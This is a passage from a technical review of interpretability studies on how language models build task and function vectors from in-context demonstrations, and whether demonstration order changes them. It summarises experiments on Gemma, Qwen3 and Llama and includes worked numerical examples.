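In 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations gave higher injection accuracy. Few-shot accuracy also rose, and the ratio between the two stayed fairly stable. If the vector held only the latest demonstration, the ratio of injection accuracy to few-shot accuracy would have fallen, so the vector must combine information from several demonstrations.

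The two exceptions were counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, as in "snake, gold, indigo" → "two". Even with 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three Gemma models, although the models improved with more demonstrations. Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that counting requires intermediate results that a single vector can't supply. That may be right, but the vectors did transfer for finding the position of the colour in such a list, which also requires going through the words.

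In Qwen3, four tasks fell below half: the two counting tasks, English to French, and picking the first of five words. The last two transferred well in Gemma, so whether a task fits into one vector depends on the model as well as the task.

A vector can improve with every demonstration and still hold much less information than the prompt. Dong and colleagues injected vectors from ten-shot prompts into LLaMA 13B and measured an average accuracy of 72.3%. An ordinary prompt with two demonstrations reached 72.9%, so on average ten demonstrations in vector form were about as effective as two in the prompt. However, two-way tasks lower the vector's average. On grammatical tasks such as forming plurals, the vector reached 85%, compared with 77% for two demonstrations.

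### Do the vectors converge?

In Gemma, the variance among vectors for the same task usually fell as demonstrations accumulated, and so did the vectors' length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). In some Qwen3 models, both tended to rise, so vectors can become more useful without becoming more alike. The variance is relevant to order because order could hardly matter in long prompts if vectors from different prompts became nearly identical.

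Part of the change in variance may reflect the change in the vectors' length. If every vector shrinks by 10%, the variance falls by 19% even though no direction has changed. As in Hendel and colleagues' comparison, the prompts differed in both demonstrations and dummy queries, so the variance is only an upper bound on the variation that order can cause. That upper bound fell for Gemma, but how much of the remaining variance is due to order is unknown.

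Comparing directions avoids the problem with length. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, function vectors from prompts with consecutive numbers of demonstrations, from 4 to 10, approached a similarity of 1. Small changes could still add up. If each added demonstration gave a similarity of 0.99, it would turn the vector by about 8 degrees, so six could turn it by up to 49 degrees. Each vector was also averaged over a task's prompts, which may have hidden an effect of order.

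The same study computed per-prompt function vectors with 0 to 10 demonstrations and compared each with the task's overall vector. In news-topic and emotion classification, the similarity tended to be lower for prompts the model answered wrongly. It was more uniform on three multiple-choice datasets. A prompt's distance from the overall vector may therefore affect accuracy in some classification tasks, but a hard query could cause both the distance and the error.

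In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) tested prompts with up to 100 demonstrations, which asked either whether one number is less than another or whether it divides the other. They plotted Llama 3's task vectors in two dimensions, using a method that tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. When there were few demonstrations, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each number of demonstrations. The clusters overlapped from about 40 demonstrations for "less than" and merged beyond 60 for "divides".

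Dutta and colleagues link this to a theorem that, in simplified attention, further demonstrations add nothing once there are more demonstrations than entries in a hidden state. But Llama 3's hidden states have thousands of entries, so 100 demonstrations can't have reached that limit. Later demonstrations probably just repeated what earlier ones had established. The researchers also used a single set for each number of demonstrations and changed only the query, so the overlap doesn't show that different sets or orders lead to the same vector.

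### Task identity and transferable vectors

A hidden state can represent a task in two senses. An observer may be able to identify the prompt's task from it, or injecting it elsewhere may make the model do that task. Li, Campbell and colleagues tested for both at the tokens that every prompt shares: the "Q", the "A", the colon after each, and the line break.

Linear decoders trained to identify the task score each candidate task by a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Once the prompt contained one full demonstration, they identified the right task from all of these tokens with almost perfect accuracy, compared with 7% for guessing. Accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, which suggests the decoders were not simply recognising words such as the country names in the capitals task.

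To test transfer, the researchers injected the hidden state of each token into the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations, after a separate search for the best layer. Only the colon before the answer worked reliably. The other tokens gave almost no correct answers on most tasks. Some of the exceptions in Qwen3 were probably cases where the answer began with the first word of the input.

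A good vector may fail because it is injected at the wrong token, even if that token matches the one it came from, so the researchers also moved states between positions. Injecting the state from the colon after "Q" at the colon before the answer partly restored performance on some tasks. In the 27-billion-parameter model, decoders trained on the other tokens also worked on the final colon, perfectly for most tasks and with 75% to 81% accuracy on list operations. The representation that decoders can read therefore overlaps with the one that transfers the task, but a readable representation is usually not enough to make the model do the task.

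A usable task vector forms at the colon before an answer, is mostly absent at the following tokens, and forms again at the next such colon. It improves from one colon to the next because each colon can attend to more demonstrations. These results count against the idea that the model keeps one task vector and refines it token by token. If it did, the hidden state at "Q" after eight demonstrations should work better than the one at the colon after two.

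Results for longer answers fit this account. When a task combined unrelated parts, such as an antonym followed by the company behind a product, the colon's vector worked only for the first part. Injecting the colon's state at the comma before the next part gave under 1% accuracy on that part. Injecting a state taken from the matching comma of a few-shot prompt gave 20% to 46% accuracy, depending on the model. Function vectors showed the same general pattern in Qwen3, but the researchers couldn't get them to work in Gemma 3.

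Demonstrations may also act through states that the task vector doesn't include. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used prompts in which the model follows a walk through a graph. The average shift that demonstrations caused at the query's graph nodes was nearly perpendicular to the task vector. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so this suggests only that the two aren't closely linked. Demonstration order could still affect the states at those nodes without changing the task vector.

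### Path and endpoint

The vectors after one, two and three demonstrations form a path, and the last of them is the endpoint. Suppose the demonstrations are "put → put", "walk → walked" and "sing → sang", and the same dummy query follows at every stage. Because of the causal mask, each vector can depend only on the demonstrations already in the prompt:

| Demonstrations read | Starting with "put" | Starting with "sing" |
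|---|---|---|
| 1 | put | sing |
| 2 | put, walk | sing, walk |
| 3 | put, walk, sing | sing, walk, put |

After one demonstration, the two prompts have no verb in common, so their vectors have to reflect different evidence. After three, they contain the same evidence. Changing the order therefore changes the intermediate vectors, except after any opening demonstrations that the orders share, but the final vectors could still be nearly the same. They are unlikely to be identical, since each demonstration's encoding depends on what came before it. The difference matters only if it is large enough to change how well the model does the task.

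Changes in the task vector can be traced within a single prompt, because every demonstration has its own arrow. In *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected the attention outputs of the early layers at each arrow and treated the difference between neighbouring arrows as the influence of one demonstration. That difference also reflects a change in the query, since the model is about to answer for "walk" at one arrow and for "sing" at the next. Using the same dummy query after every demonstration, in separate runs, would remove this confound.

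Averaging the vectors along the path worked better than earlier extraction methods. Li, Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.2% in Llama-2-7B over six datasets of word mappings and facts, when the final prompt contained no demonstrations. The last vector on the path, which draws on the most demonstrations, is therefore not necessarily the best one a prompt provides. The average may do better mainly because it cancels the influence of individual queries.

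### The additive account

In the additive account, the task vector accumulates like the log-odds sum in the film-review example. Each demonstration adds a fixed amount, so changing the order changes the intermediate vectors but not the final one.

With the three verbs, the two competing tasks might be past tense and copying. "Put → put" is an ambiguous demonstration, one that fits both. Suppose the model takes the repeated word as a mild sign of copying, so that this pair adds −0.5 to the log-odds of past tense, while "walk → walked" adds 1.5 and "sing → sang" adds 2. Starting from zero, the log-odds develop like this:

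| Demonstrations read | put, walk, sing | sing, walk, put |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 (38%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| 2 | 1.0 (73%) | 3.5 (97%) |
| 3 | 3.0 (95%) | 3.0 (95%) |

The percentages are the probabilities of past tense. After one demonstration they are 50 points apart, and at the end they are equal.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a learning curve from this account, in which every demonstration multiplies the odds by the same factor. On small transformers trained on synthetic text, they fitted the curve to the first 5% of the data points and predicted the rest with a relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law. The derivation assumes all demonstrations are identical, so the good fit is not evidence about the effect of order.

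Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, added vectors to the same equation. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that fit a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. Activation steering means adding a vector to the model's hidden states, scaled by a strength m. They model the log-odds of the personality after N demonstrations as

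$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

Here b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the strength of the evidence, α controls how quickly further demonstrations lose value, and a is the effect of the vector. With α = 0, every demonstration would add the same amount of evidence. Fitting the data required α to be above zero, so the evidence grew more slowly than the number of demonstrations.

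The added vector can replace some demonstrations. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the log-odds reach zero after nine demonstrations, or after four if steering adds 2 to the log-odds. On data held out from the fit, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

In another experiment, however, Bigelow and colleagues scaled steering vectors to the same length and found that those built from several demonstrations had a weaker effect than those built from a single question. They couldn't explain why. Injected task vectors, by contrast, improved with more demonstrations, so findings about one kind of vector may not apply to the other.

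Under the additive account, two endpoints can also be far apart as vectors. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds depend only on the hidden state's component along a single direction. Two vectors with the same component therefore give the same log-odds, however much they differ in the thousands of other directions.

### What would contradict it

A flattening curve rules out equal steps, but it leaves open whether the endpoint depends on order. Several rules make the evidence from equally strong demonstrations grow more and more slowly. The table applies four rules to the verbs, with the final log-odds of past tense for each order:

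| Rule | put, walk, sing | sing, walk, put |
|---|---|---|
| Add fixed amounts | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Add fixed amounts, then take the square root of the total | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Weight the positions by 1, 0.41 and 0.32 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Shrink the running total to 60% before each addition | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The square root corresponds to α = 0.5 and gives the same result for both orders. The position weights give early demonstrations more influence, while shrinking the running total gives late ones more. If every demonstration were worth 1, the square root and the position weights would both give 1, 1.41 and 1.73, so they would produce the same learning curve. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over many prompts, in which order effects would largely cancel out.

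The discount that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips shrinks the running total. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect when a tool or a user proposes an answer to the model. On arithmetic questions, nine models gave their own initial log-odds a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1, and evidence that arrived in sequence produced order effects. Demonstrations may not work the same way, because a proposed answer competes with one that the model already favours.

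A more direct test is to measure how much the same demonstration adds at different positions in the prompt. If "put → put" adds −0.5 at the start and −2 at the end, demonstrations don't add fixed amounts. That wouldn't prove that the endpoint depends on order, because the steps also vary under Bayes' rule when there are more than two possible tasks. Suppose past tense, copying and past participle start out equally likely. "Walk → walked" is evidence only against copying, and "beat → beat" only against the participle, which would be "beaten". If each demonstration makes the task it counts against ten times less likely relative to the other two, the first demonstration adds 0.6 to the log-odds of past tense and the second adds 1.7, whichever order they come in. Both orders take the log-odds from −0.7 to 1.6.

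Different orders of the same demonstrations contradict every order-free account only if they lead to different endpoints. The test of order alone suggested for country-to-capital vectors could reveal such a difference if the researcher compared the final log-odds. Equal injection accuracies would be weaker evidence that the endpoints match, because log-odds of 3 and 5 both give past tense a probability above 95%. The model could therefore answer nearly every query correctly after either order, even if the order had changed the evidence considerably.

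## How single demonstrations combine into one function vector

Whether two orders of the same demonstrations produce the same final vector depends on how the model combines the demonstrations. Two studies with overlapping teams at Saarland University examined this in word-mapping prompts. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced the paths by which information from the demonstrations reaches the last token. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each demonstration contributes to the function vector.

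### Aggregation and contextualisation

Bakalova and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-2 2B, a small open Google model, on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising a word, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

They tested which attention links between parts of the prompt the model needs. To cut the link from "Paris" to the last arrow, for example, they replaced the keys and values that the arrow gets from "Paris" with ones from a prompt of random words. All other tokens still got the original keys and values from "Paris".

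The simplest candidate circuit had no links between demonstrations. Each answer attends to its own input, and the last token, an arrow, attends to all the answers and to the query. Collecting the demonstrations at the last token is called aggregation. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations. The last column shows accuracy after adding the links between demonstrations that the researchers selected for each task (none for copying).

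| Task | Full model | Aggregation only | With selected links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising | 99% | 55% | 97% |

Aggregation alone kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two. Those two need contextualisation, in which a demonstration's representation takes in information from earlier demonstrations. Larger models don't always depend less on contextualisation. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, aggregation alone reached 80% accuracy on the capitals task, close to the full model's 89%, but only 34% on the capitalising task, where the full model reached 100%.

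When the task is naming capital cities, the links between demonstrations mostly carry information about the kind of word involved. Accuracy fell when Bakalova and colleagues fed these links random words, but not when they fed them the wrong capitals. When the task was capitalising words and the prompt had three demonstrations, the links also carried some information about the task itself.

Contextualisation happens mostly in the lower half of the network and aggregation in the middle and upper layers. Most of the top ten function-vector heads for each task carry information from the demonstrations' answers to the last arrow. Aggregation therefore largely produces the function vector, but contextualisation has already changed the information these heads collect.

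In another test, the researchers supplied the last arrow with keys and values from different demonstrations of the same task, and accuracy didn't fall. This suggests that the task matters at the last arrow, not the particular words. If "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" deliver the same task information, swapping them should make little difference.

### Ambiguous demonstrations

Demonstrations don't always deliver the same information. "Put → put" fits both past tense and copying, while "sing → sang" fits only past tense. Bakalova and colleagues replaced some of the verbs in ten-shot past-tense prompts with ambiguous ones, at random positions:

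| Ambiguous demonstrations out of ten | Full model | Aggregation only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 93% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 98% | 80% |
| 7 | 95% | 56% |

With seven ambiguous verbs, the full model still scored 95%, but aggregation alone scored 56%, and most of the wrong answers were copies of the query. These accuracies come from 100 test queries, so the 56% has a standard error of about 5 points. Restoring the links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring answers raised accuracy only to 68%. Restoring a larger set of links, including some through the arrows, raised it to about 90%.

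Contextualisation could resolve the ambiguity in two ways. The representation of "put → put" might incorporate information from "sing → sang" and come to represent past tense. Or the representation of "sing → sang" might incorporate information about the repeated verbs and change so that it can override them. Because of the causal mask, a demonstration's representation can change in these ways only if the demonstration comes later in the prompt than those that influence it.

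To distinguish the two, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the last arrow gets from one type of demonstration. They took the replacements from prompts whose verbs were all ambiguous or all unambiguous, so the replacements contained no information about the other type. Accuracy was 90% before this patching.

| Demonstrations patched | Replacement from an all-ambiguous prompt | Replacement from an all-unambiguous prompt |
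|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous ones | 90% | 94% |
| The three unambiguous ones | 2% | 46% |

Patching the ambiguous demonstrations did not reduce accuracy. They may take in information from unambiguous ones, but the model can identify the right task without it. The fall to 2% is unsurprising, because that patch removes every clear example of past tense. The fall to 46% is more informative, because the replacements were valid past-tense demonstrations. Accuracy roughly halved because they had never been in a prompt with ambiguous verbs, so the change that matters is in the unambiguous demonstrations.

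The patch replaced keys and values together, so the 46% could mean that the replacements received too little attention, that their content was too weak, or both.

### Sub-vectors and their weights

Wang and colleagues separated attention from content in six Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used five ordinary word-mapping tasks and five with ambiguous demonstrations. In the ambiguous English-to-French task, "menu → menu" could be translation or copying, while "soldier → soldat" is clearly translation.

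They computed a function vector for each prompt, using 20 attention heads for Gemma-2 2B. They measured a vector's quality by its injection accuracy at the best combination of layer and scale.

For each demonstration, they also extracted a sub-vector. They let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and added up the same heads' outputs. They then tried to rebuild the full function vector as a weighted sum:

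$$v(p)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

Here vᵢ is the sub-vector of the demonstration in position i, and wᵢ is its weight. One set of weights was fitted to a whole batch of prompts, so the third demonstration has the same weight in every prompt in the batch.

In Gemma-2 2B, with three or five demonstrations, the rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones. The mean R², the share of variation that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875. Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that the rebuilt vectors, when injected, achieved at least 97% of the real vectors' accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, the cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.97, and the injection accuracy was 82% to 112% of that of the real vectors.

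Dong and colleagues had proposed such a sum for task vectors. An attention head's output is already a weighted average, but this does not guarantee that the sum will fit well. The attention weights vary from prompt to prompt, and masking can change the last token's query vector. The fit also has to use one weight per position for all 20 heads, although each head distributes its attention differently.

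When Wang and colleagues scrambled the directions of the sub-vectors, the cosine similarity fell to almost zero. It was often still 0.80 to 0.85 when they used sub-vectors from other prompts for the same task. Much of a function vector's direction is therefore shared by all prompts for the task. Using a prompt's own sub-vectors raises the similarity from 0.85 to 0.925 or more, but this improvement can't all be credited to the demonstrations, because those sub-vectors also contain information from that prompt's query.

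The choice of heads also limits what the sum can describe. Wang and colleagues selected theirs by Todd and colleagues' procedure, which doesn't work equally well on every task. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used prompts in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to infer a constant and add it to a number. The 33 heads ranked highest by Todd and colleagues' procedure gave an injection accuracy of 31%, compared with 85% for 33 heads that Hu and colleagues found by optimisation.

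### Position weights with and without contextualisation

Wang and colleagues also ran each model with attention between demonstrations blocked, to see what contextualisation contributes. This made the model encode each demonstration in isolation, as in the aggregation-only circuit. The table gives the fitted weights for Gemma-2 2B with five demonstrations. In the ambiguous task, the unambiguous verbs were in positions 2 and 4.

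| Task and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital, isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country to capital, in context | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, isolated | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Past tense, in context | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous past tense, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, in context | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

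In the two ordinary tasks, the weights of isolated demonstrations rise steadily towards the end of the prompt. This resembles recency-label bias, except that the later demonstrations have more influence on the representation of the task, rather than on the score of a particular label. When the demonstrations are contextualised, the last one no longer dominates.

In the ambiguous task, contextualisation raises the weight at position 4 and reduces the weight of the last demonstration, at position 5, from 0.35 to about zero. These changes are better evidence of a preference for unambiguous verbs than the large weight at position 2, because position 2 also has the largest weight in both ordinary tasks.

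Because of contextualisation, a sub-vector from the intact model includes whatever its demonstration took in from earlier ones. Moving a demonstration can therefore change its sub-vector as well as its weight, so a good fit doesn't imply that each demonstration adds the same amount in every order.

Hu and colleagues found evidence in their addition prompts that a demonstration's signal depends on the signals before it. When one demonstration's signal was wrong, later signals often pointed in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the error. If a demonstration's signal depends on earlier errors, it should change when the demonstration moves to the front. The final vector could still be the same in every order if the corrections were complete.

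### Attention to late and to unambiguous demonstrations

The function-vector heads' attention is distributed similarly to the weights. With five isolated country-to-capital demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, the first got 12% of the attention and the last got 22%. The rest went to other parts of the prompt, such as the query.

For prompts with ten demonstrations, Wang and colleagues summarised the distribution of attention by its centre, the average position weighted by attention. Equal attention to all ten would put the centre at 5.5.

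| Task | Isolated | In context | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 5.98 | 5.44 | −0.54 |
| Athlete to sport | 6.05 | 5.39 | −0.66 |
| Park to country | 5.89 | 5.58 | −0.31 |
| Present to past tense | 5.99 | 5.47 | −0.52 |
| English to French | 6.04 | 5.91 | −0.13 |

The reported shift is about 0.4 to 0.6 positions towards the start on nearly all ordinary tasks, but individual values range from 0.13 to 0.66. The isolated centres are only about half a position later than 5.5, so a shift of this size is enough to remove most of the recency effect. With three demonstrations, contextualisation moved the centre slightly later on four of the five tasks, so it may not have an evening-out effect in very short prompts.

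In ambiguous prompts, contextualisation concentrates attention instead of evening it out. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with ten past-tense demonstrations, of which the third, sixth and ninth were unambiguous:

| Attention in Gemma-2 2B | Isolated | In context |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3, unambiguous | 9% | 27% |
| Position 6, unambiguous | 10% | 18% |
| Position 9, unambiguous | 13% | 16% |
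| All three unambiguous | 32% | 61% |
| All seven ambiguous | 54% | 34% |

Of the three unambiguous demonstrations, the earliest got the least attention in isolation and the most in context. Contextualisation can therefore reverse the recency effect among the demonstrations that identify the task.

Even when each demonstration is encoded in isolation, the heads favour unambiguous ones a little, giving an unambiguous verb about 1.4 times as much attention as an ambiguous one on average. They can tell the two apart because "put → put" visibly repeats its input and "sing → sang" doesn't. When the demonstrations are contextualised, the ratio rises to about 4.2.

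Wang and colleagues confirmed that the isolated preference comes from the demonstrations' keys. They held the last token's query vector fixed and gave ambiguous demonstrations the keys of unambiguous ones from other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. Giving unambiguous demonstrations ambiguous keys had a similar effect.

### Routing against content

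A function vector could improve because the heads attend to more useful demonstrations (routing) or because the demonstrations they attend to have better content. Query and key vectors control the routing, and value vectors supply the content. Wang and colleagues took the routing and the content from either the isolated run or the intact run and measured injection accuracy for all four combinations.

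They write the accuracy as F(QK, V), with 0 for isolated and 1 for contextualised. The effect of contextualised routing may depend on which values it is combined with. They therefore average its effect over both kinds of value, a method called the Shapley value:

$$\phi_{QK}=\tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The contribution of the values, φ_V, is the same average with the roles exchanged. The two contributions always add up to the total gain. Suppose, for example, that the accuracies are as follows:

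| | Isolated values | Contextualised values |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated routing | 30% | 35% |
| Contextualised routing | 50% | 60% |

Contextualised routing adds 20 points with isolated values and 25 with contextualised ones, so its Shapley value is 22.5 points. Contextualised values add 5 points without contextualised routing and 10 with it, so their Shapley value is 7.5 points. The two Shapley values sum to the 30-point gain.

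Wang and colleagues calculated both values for every combination of model, task and number of demonstrations. For ambiguous tasks, they did this with each of two placements of the unambiguous demonstrations. They counted a contribution as active if it was at least 5 points.

| Active contribution | Ordinary prompts | Ambiguous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 25 | 93 |
| Values only | 5 | 3 |
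| Both | 12 | 53 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 |
| Total | 90 | 180 |

In ambiguous prompts, contextualised routing helped in 146 of 180 cases and contextualised values helped in 56. The threshold counts only improvements, so a case where contextualised values lowered accuracy by 10 points is counted the same as one where they had no effect. Wang and colleagues note that contextualised values sometimes did harm.

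With the routing held fixed, contextualised values changed the direction of a task's average function vector only moderately (cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.98). In ambiguous tasks, they tended to move it closer to the average vector from all-unambiguous prompts. However, the change in values improves accuracy less reliably than the change in routing does.

These results suggest that the 46% in Bakalova and colleagues' patching test mainly reflects a loss of attention. The demonstrations taken from all-unambiguous prompts had the right content, but their keys had not adjusted to ambiguous neighbours. Patching only the keys in those prompts would test this directly.

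In ordinary prompts, neither contribution reached 5 points in more than half the cases. This seems to conflict with the finding that aggregation alone fails on capitals and capitalising, but that experiment measured the model's own answers and also blocked information flowing from earlier inputs to the query. Injecting a function vector into a separate prompt doesn't test that path, and searching for the best scale may compensate for a weak vector.

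The last token's query vector also affects the routing. Wang and colleagues replaced either the demonstrations or the query word in a prompt, then inserted the resulting query vector into the original prompt. On one ambiguous task with ten demonstrations, injection accuracy was 52% with the original query vector, 39% with the query word replaced and 19% with the demonstrations replaced. Replacing the demonstrations shifted attention towards the ambiguous demonstrations, while replacing the query word mainly reduced total attention to the demonstrations. In the ambiguous capitalisation task, the query word had more influence on which demonstrations the heads preferred.

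### What the sum implies for order

The weighted sum makes it possible to derive when order should affect the function vector. Neither study tested these predictions directly. Suppose first that the position weights and the sub-vectors stay the same when demonstrations move. If demonstrations a and b are in positions i and j, exchanging them changes the function vector by

$$\Delta v=(w_i-w_j)(v_b-v_a)$$

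Swapping two demonstrations doesn't change the function vector if their positions have equal weights or their sub-vectors are equal. The sub-vectors should be nearly equal in a prompt with ten clear country-to-capital demonstrations, but they aren't in one that mixes "put → put" with "sing → sang".

An invented three-shot prompt with two ambiguous verbs and one unambiguous verb shows how large the effect could be. Each sub-vector has one number for copying and one for past tense, and the larger total determines the task. Each ambiguous verb has the sub-vector (0.8, 0.2), the unambiguous verb has (0, 1), and the position weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

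| Position of the unambiguous verb | Copying | Past tense | Task performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.36 | Copying |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.44 | Copying |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.60 | Past tense |

When the unambiguous verb comes last, the two ambiguous verbs together contribute 0.5 × 0.2 to past tense and the unambiguous verb contributes 0.5 × 1, for a total of 0.60. When the unambiguous verb comes first, the total is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. Reordering the same three demonstrations therefore changes which task the model does. Past tense has the larger share whenever the unambiguous verb's weight is above 0.375.

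The next table gives a slightly more realistic calculation. It keeps the invented sub-vectors but uses the five weights that Wang and colleagues fitted to ordinary past-tense prompts, rescaled to sum to one. Each prompt in the table has two unambiguous verbs and three ambiguous ones, and each entry is the past-tense component of the resulting vector.

| Positions of the unambiguous verbs | Isolated weights | Contextualised weights |
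|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

With isolated weights, the component ranges from 0.40 to 0.67, and the best place for the unambiguous verbs is at the end. With contextualised weights, placements differ by at most 0.13, and putting these verbs last is hardly better than putting them first. Evening out the position weights therefore roughly halves the predicted order effect, although some placements still fall on different sides of 0.5.

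The weights so far depend only on position, but the function-vector heads also attend more to unambiguous demonstrations. Multiplying the unambiguous verb's weight by the attention ratio, then rescaling the weights to sum to one, adds this effect to the three-shot example. The ratios of 1.4 and 4.2 come from the ten-shot prompts above.

| Preference for the unambiguous verb | Past tense if it is last | Past tense if it is first |
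|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1.4 times, as in isolation | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 4.2 times, as in context | 0.85 | 0.61 |

With the contextualised preference, the model does the past-tense task in both orders. But an unambiguous verb may not get that preference when it comes first, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the ambiguous verbs after it. Its key and value are then the same as in a prompt without those verbs. In the patching test, an unambiguous demonstration without information about ambiguous neighbours is much less effective. If the verb's preference stayed at 1.4, the past-tense component would be 0.41, and which task the model does would again depend on the order.

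Putting the unambiguous verbs first is probably the worst case. The last token's query vector depends on all the demonstrations and could still direct attention to the first one. The later ambiguous verbs can also take in information from "sing → sang", which might reduce the attention their own keys receive. The patching test showed that changes in the ambiguous demonstrations aren't needed when placement is random, but it didn't isolate prompts in which the unambiguous verbs come first. The prediction for that order is therefore between 0.41 and 0.61, which leaves the task undecided.

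### How the predictions compare with the tested placements

Wang and colleagues used two placements in each ambiguous task to limit the influence of position. One put the unambiguous demonstrations in positions 2 and 4 out of five, or 3, 6 and 9 out of ten. Every unambiguous demonstration therefore came after at least one ambiguous one, so this placement can't show what happens when no ambiguous demonstration comes before an unambiguous one.

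The unambiguous verb in position 3 had two ambiguous verbs before it, and the attention it received tripled. The one in position 9 had six, and its attention rose by only a quarter. These results count against a simple version of the prediction, in which an unambiguous demonstration's gain in attention grows with the number of ambiguous demonstrations before it. Two ambiguous verbs may be enough, or the earliest unambiguous verb may gain for another reason, such as being the first to rule out copying. Either way, weights that rise towards the end, like 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, don't describe the contextualised model's attention among unambiguous verbs.

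Contextualised routing improved the function vector in 146 of 180 ambiguous cases, which were split evenly between the two placements. Even if all 34 exceptions belonged to one placement, routing would still have helped in 56 of its 90 cases, so the benefit appears in both. This count doesn't show whether the two placements produced equally good vectors.

Bakalova and colleagues' three-shot results are closer to the invented example. With two ambiguous verbs and one unambiguous verb, the full model scored 66% and aggregation alone scored 34%. If the ambiguous verbs were placed at random, as in the ten-shot prompts, the unambiguous verb came first in about a third of the prompts. A model that failed only on those prompts would score about 67%, but so would one that failed on a third of prompts regardless of order. Sorting the answers by the position of the unambiguous verb would distinguish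 these two patterns of failure.

Wang and colleagues also analyse a theoretical one-layer model that chooses between two tasks and has no position information. In its best solution, ambiguous demonstrations get no attention whenever the prompt contains an unambiguous one, and all unambiguous demonstrations of a task have the same sub-vector, so the function vector is the same in every order. Gemma-2 2B only approaches this solution, since the seven ambiguous verbs in the ten-shot prompt still got 34% of the attention.

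An experiment supports the broader prediction that order matters when demonstrations show different tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B demonstrations of two simple tasks, replacing words with their opposites and swapping the order of words, along with demonstrations that combined the two. Accuracy on the combined task varied drastically depending on whether its demonstrations came first, in the middle or last, or were shuffled among the others. The experiment moved whole blocks of demonstrations and measured only accuracy, so the function vector may not have caused the differences.

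## What classification prompts rely on

The large accuracy swings reported in 2021 came from classification prompts, which repeat a few labels. Most of the evidence on function vectors comes from word mappings such as country to capital, where every demonstration has a different answer and the correct answer is usually not in the prompt. A film-review prompt already contains the word "Positive", so the model could find a similar review and copy its label without forming a vector for the task. If so, any effect of demonstration order on function vectors might have little to do with the accuracy swings on film reviews.

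### Local and global task vectors

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task in LLaMA-7B and several other open models. In a knowledge task, such as naming capitals, the model probably learned the pairs in training, so the demonstrations only have to show which relation is meant. In a categorisation task, the demonstrations have to define the rule. The paper's main example labels a string 1 if it is longer than five characters and 0 otherwise, as in "aab is 0. abaabb is 1."

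A single capital pair nearly identifies its task, but finding the length threshold takes more than one labeled string. A three-character string with the label 0 and a nine-character string with the label 1 leave six possible thresholds. Another string rules out some of these only if it is four to eight characters long.

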